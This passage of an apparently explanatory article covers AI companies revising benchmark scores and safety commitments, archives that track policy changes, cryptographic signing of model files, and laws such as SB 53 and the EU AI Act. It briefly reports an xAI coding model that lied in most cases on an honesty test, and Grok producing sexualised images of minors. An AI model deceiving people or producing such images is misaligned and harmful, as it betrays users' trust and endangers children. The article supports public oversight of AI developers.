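Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rose from 9.8 points to 19.6, then fell to 14.6. Not every edit helped OpenAI, since Fable's score on a healthcare test rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI replied that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, test software and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. That variation may explain the smaller changes, but a drop of almost ten points for a competitor's model needs a more specific explanation.

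Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes didn't surprise him. He would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

OpenAI also deleted a line from its technical paper on GPT-4.5 within hours of publishing it in February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The line described the model as "not a frontier model". Two months later, the company openly published a new version of its safety framework that no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments (Fortune, 2025).

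Changes that a company discloses can still be hard to find. Anthropic once promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's main version history didn't flag that it had dropped this promise. A marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed the change.

### Outsiders who keep copies

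Several groups save copies of AI companies' policies so that they don't depend on the companies' changelogs. Open Terms Archive has saved 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Its earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 141 documents from 48 services but stopped in December 2025. The need extends beyond AI, since internet platforms often change their policies with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice, according to Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026).

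Saving two copies a day can miss short-lived text. OpenAI's sentence about GPT-4.5 could have appeared and disappeared between saves. The Internet Archive caught the Astra edits because it saved the page several times that afternoon, but even those snapshots left a gap of about two hours.

Readers also have to trust whoever kept the copy. ConductAtlas, a commercial tracker, advertises in *AI & SaaS intelligence* that it archives documents "with cryptographic evidence". If that means hashes that only ConductAtlas keeps, they add little for readers who don't trust ConductAtlas. Matching copies from two independent archives would be more convincing.

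The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a site called Watchtower that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and whether the companies follow them. In one case Gallagher describes, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. The text of the rule hadn't changed, so a tracker that only compared copies of the policy would have raised no alert.

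### Signed model files

Outsiders can verify more about model files than about any of these documents. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype on Kaggle, the company's platform for sharing models and datasets. Kaggle signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and records the signature in Sigstore's log. It then checks the signature and displays the model as "signed". Users can also download the signature and repeat the check themselves.

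Automatic signing should raise the number of signed models, but each signature then proves only that someone was logged in to the uploader's account. OpenSSF says in one place that the format is integrated into Kaggle and in another calls the work an experiment, so the case study is weak evidence that ordinary Kaggle downloads carry signatures. Hugging Face shows the SHA-256 hash of each large file and lets authors sign their commits, but doesn't require signatures.

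OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it, when someone selects it for an application, and when it becomes the input for another model. A company that does this and runs the model itself knows which weights it is using. Customers of a hosted model can't verify this, even with OpenAI's fingerprint codes, though Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a rare exception.

### What the law requires

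California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review the framework every year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model. If they redact anything, they must explain why and keep the unredacted text for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too little to deter companies of this size.

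New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made them keep an unredacted copy, with the date of every revision, until five years after the model's last use. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

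The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to regulators on request. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the code requires a safety framework for the most capable models that describes, at least at a high level, how the company assesses and reduces risks. Each revision needs a changelog, a version number and a date. Companies keep their records for ten years but have to publish only summaries, and only where these help assess or reduce the risks.

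None of these rules requires a signature, a hash or a public log for a published framework or report. The EU code comes closest, as it asks companies to protect their documentation from unintended alteration. Its standard form also has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a secure hash if people download the model. Companies fill in this field only where such evidence is available, and they needn't publish the form. The AI Act mentions cryptographic methods, but as a way to mark AI-generated content.

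A regulator may be unable to tell which system a document describes. Ristea and Mavroudis give the example of reports in December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. European and US authorities responded, but it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which one xAI had deployed to fix the problem.

The law may also apply to a different document from the one outsiders watch. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher calls this framework much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development from the voluntary policy. A perfect record of that policy would prove what Anthropic had promised, but not that the law required it to keep the promise.

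### Should companies do more?

Supporters of signing want software to do the checking. Mihai Maruseac, who works on model signing at Google, hopes that every claim about an AI system will one day be tamperproof, tied to an identity and verifiable with tools that developers already use. Investigators could then trace an incident through all the components at once. Ristea and Mavroudis make a similar case for audits, arguing that an auditor who can't tell whether a system has changed has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as coming from an uncertified system.

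A reliable history would also help settle disputes about what companies promised. In July 2026 the reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause at specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone judging that charge needs the earlier text. The US Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, may need it too. Brinsa expects the commission to treat published safety statements as evidence under consumer-protection law.

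Cost is a serious objection to some of these measures. Ristea and Mavroudis, who favour attestation for audits, concede that using it for commercial AI services would take special hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist. Signing a PDF is far cheaper, and a company that already signs its software could sign its risk reports too with little extra work.

Anthropic says it redacts text that could help people misuse a model, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. A company can withhold text for these reasons and still sign the public version and publish a hash of the full one.

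Gallagher worries mainly about false assurance. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its legal framework would probably find that it had, because in her view the company designed the framework to be easy to pass. She wants an independent body to write the standards, as happens in accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument also applies to writing a particular signature format into law, but it applies less to requiring that outsiders be able to detect changes.

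The last objection is that few people would check. Software can compare hashes, but somebody has to decide whether a difference matters. In one alert about OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, ConductAtlas reported that the only change was a new entry in a list of related blog posts, and rated it low severity.
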